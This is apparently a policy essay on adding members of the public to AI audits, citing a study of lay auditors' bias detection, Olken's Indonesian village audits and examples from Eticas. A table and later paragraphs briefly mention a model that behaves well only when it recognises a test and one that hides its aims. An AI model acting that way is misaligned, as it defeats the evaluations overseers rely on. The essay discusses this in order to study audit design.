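People without a connection to the problem are less reliable auditors. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people recruited online to audit AI systems that governments might use, such as one that decided who should get public housing first. Each person read descriptions of up to three of 13 systems and said which groups each system might harm. The researchers compared the answers with their own list for each system.

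Participants named at least one of the groups the researchers expected in 81.5% of cases, but on average they named only about half of those groups. Every participant named at least one for the housing system, where the possible harm is fairly obvious, but only 30% did for a system that evaluated educational material.

Participants nearly always thought of race and national origin when those were on the list. They thought of age only 43% of the time, and of whether someone was a parent only 29%. So an audit with a public member could easily overlook a hiring model that gives older applicants lower scores. If two members each independently had a 43% chance of thinking of age, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that neither did. An auditor who is worried about bias against older applicants should therefore include some of them in the audit.

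The scoring method may understate what the participants contributed. They also named groups that the researchers hadn't listed for any system, such as veterans and people of a particular marital status, and the researchers counted these as false positives. Many probably were, but the researchers would also have counted a real discovery as a mistake, which is a problem if the purpose of asking the public is to find harms that experts overlook.

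Other features of the study may have made participants look better than ordinary members of the public would. To take part, they had to watch a video about bias in AI and answer questions on it correctly. They then worked through an example with answers from a fictional social worker who cared about housing and unemployment. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this character may have steered people towards concerns about equality. Participants also read descriptions of systems instead of testing real ones, and had nothing personal at stake.

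### How serious a problem seems

Jackson and colleagues also asked participants how risky a mistake by each system would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers were sensible on the whole, with average ratings of 4.3 for a system that detects immigration fraud and 3.2 for one that optimises renewable energy.

However, the ratings depended heavily on who gave them. The researchers had scored each system's severity on a five-point scale, and each extra point raised participants' ratings by only 0.14, so moving from the mildest score to the most severe would add about 0.56 points. Some participants were consistently stricter than others, and being one standard deviation stricter than average raised a participant's ratings by about the same amount (0.57 points).

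A company that wanted mild ratings could choose lenient people for the panel, and outsiders might never notice. The study found no link between people's gender, age, income, education or minority status and how risky they thought the systems were, so a panel could look demographically balanced and still be lenient. It would be safer to choose members at random from a suitable group, or to have candidates rate a few sample cases and pick people with a range of views.

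A larger panel would also help. If members' strictness varied as it did in this study, the average rating of a two-person panel would typically be about 0.4 points too high or too low. With 12 people, the typical error would fall below 0.2. California's abandoned commission, with its two public seats, would have depended a good deal on who filled them.

With only 110 participants, the study could have missed moderate differences between groups, so it doesn't rule out an effect of personal background. People may also judge more severely when a system threatens their own income or home. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding people with that much at stake to an audit changes the severity ratings in its report.

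### What reaches the public

There is no good evidence on whether including public representatives in an audit leads to more of it being published. Eticas shares code and other material from its audits, while taking care to protect the people who gave it data. It can do this because it works from outside the company it audits, usually without the company's help, so it has no access agreement that lets the company redact the report. A community group that joined an audit inside the company would probably have to sign such an agreement, and could then publish less than it does now.

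The Indonesian experiment does show what can happen when an audit's audience has some power. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were breaches of procedure. 38% of villages hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% had missing receipts. Findings like these rarely prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

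Village heads still had reason to worry, because the auditors read the findings out to people who could vote them out. Olken found that audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and he estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%. He couldn't assign elections at random, so the villages with upcoming elections may have differed from the rest in other ways.

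Unlike an elected official, an AI developer's chief executive doesn't need the public's votes. Publishing an audit finding about a developer would therefore probably have less effect than publishing one about an official, unless a regulator, a large customer or the company's board was willing to act on it.

Invitations with comment forms didn't lead villagers to raise corruption at more meetings than invitations alone did, but they did make serious action more likely. Olken thinks people were more willing to support a critic once they had heard how many neighbours agreed. An auditor could try something similar by publishing the number of complaints behind a finding, which would make it harder for a developer to dismiss the finding as one person's grievance.

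### Harms people feel and faults they cannot see

Public members are likely to be much more useful for finding some faults than others. The examples in the table range from faults that people notice on their own to faults that only a specialist could find.

| Fault | Who could discover it | What public members could add |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify for a benefit when she does | The claimant, if she checks | Individual cases and an account of the damage |
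| A hiring model marks down older applicants | Someone who compares many applicants | People willing to share their data, and a demand for the test |
| A model behaves well only when it recognises a test | A specialist with access to the model | A demand that the auditor look for it |

Olken's study of Indonesian road projects gives some idea of how well ordinary people can detect hidden faults. Olken thinks villagers failed to protect the road materials because they had too little to gain personally, not because they knew too little. As evidence, he found that their suspicions were more accurate about inflated prices for materials than about missing wages, yet they protected the wages.

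However, their suspicions were almost unrelated to whether the road contained less material than the accounts listed. A road with too thin a layer of rock looks much like a good one until it wears out, so the engineers had to dig into it to tell the difference. Lack of knowledge probably mattered too, at least for this kind of theft.

Many serious faults at an AI developer are invisible to people outside the company. If engineers switched off a monitoring system for two weeks during a training run, the model's users wouldn't notice. A public representative on an audit could ask whether the monitoring had been on the whole time, but would need someone with access to the records to find out. These studies give no evidence that members of the public would be good at detecting a model that hides its aims.

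Specialists are also more likely to think of these faults without prompting. METR and Apollo Research already look for concealed behaviour in models, so a public member who asked for it would often request work the auditor had planned. She would add more by asking about risks that specialists tend to leave out.

Age bias in hiring is a more promising case. Suppose a model rejects 70% of older applicants and 60% of equally qualified younger ones. No applicant could detect this from their own rejection, but an auditor with data on roughly 350 applicants from each age group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. An organisation of older jobseekers could help to find these applicants, as Cedown Jerez found volunteers for the insurance audit.

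People also have some legal rights to evidence that an outside auditor does not have. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues point out that European data protection law lets individuals ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. If several hundred applicants did this and gave the results to an auditor, the auditor could begin work without the developer's permission. However, the data might not include the model's score or the reasons for it, and the volunteers might not be typical applicants.

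A developer's own staff are often better placed than the public to find faults inside the company. In Catalonia, prison workers themselves revealed their reluctance to contradict RisCanvi. In Indonesia, the workers whose wages were missing were apparently the ones who caught the wage theft. A staff representative might do more than a consumer representative to uncover a skipped test, as long as the developer couldn't punish her for mentioning it.

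A fairly cheap experiment could show how much public members change an audit team's chance of finding each kind of fault. Researchers could plant faults of all three kinds in a test system and its records, then randomly choose some audit teams to include public members with a say over scope. If those teams found more of the hiring bias but no more of the hidden behaviour, developers and regulators would know which audits to add public members to. The researchers would have to give every team the same budget, or the teams with public members might find more faults just because they had more people.
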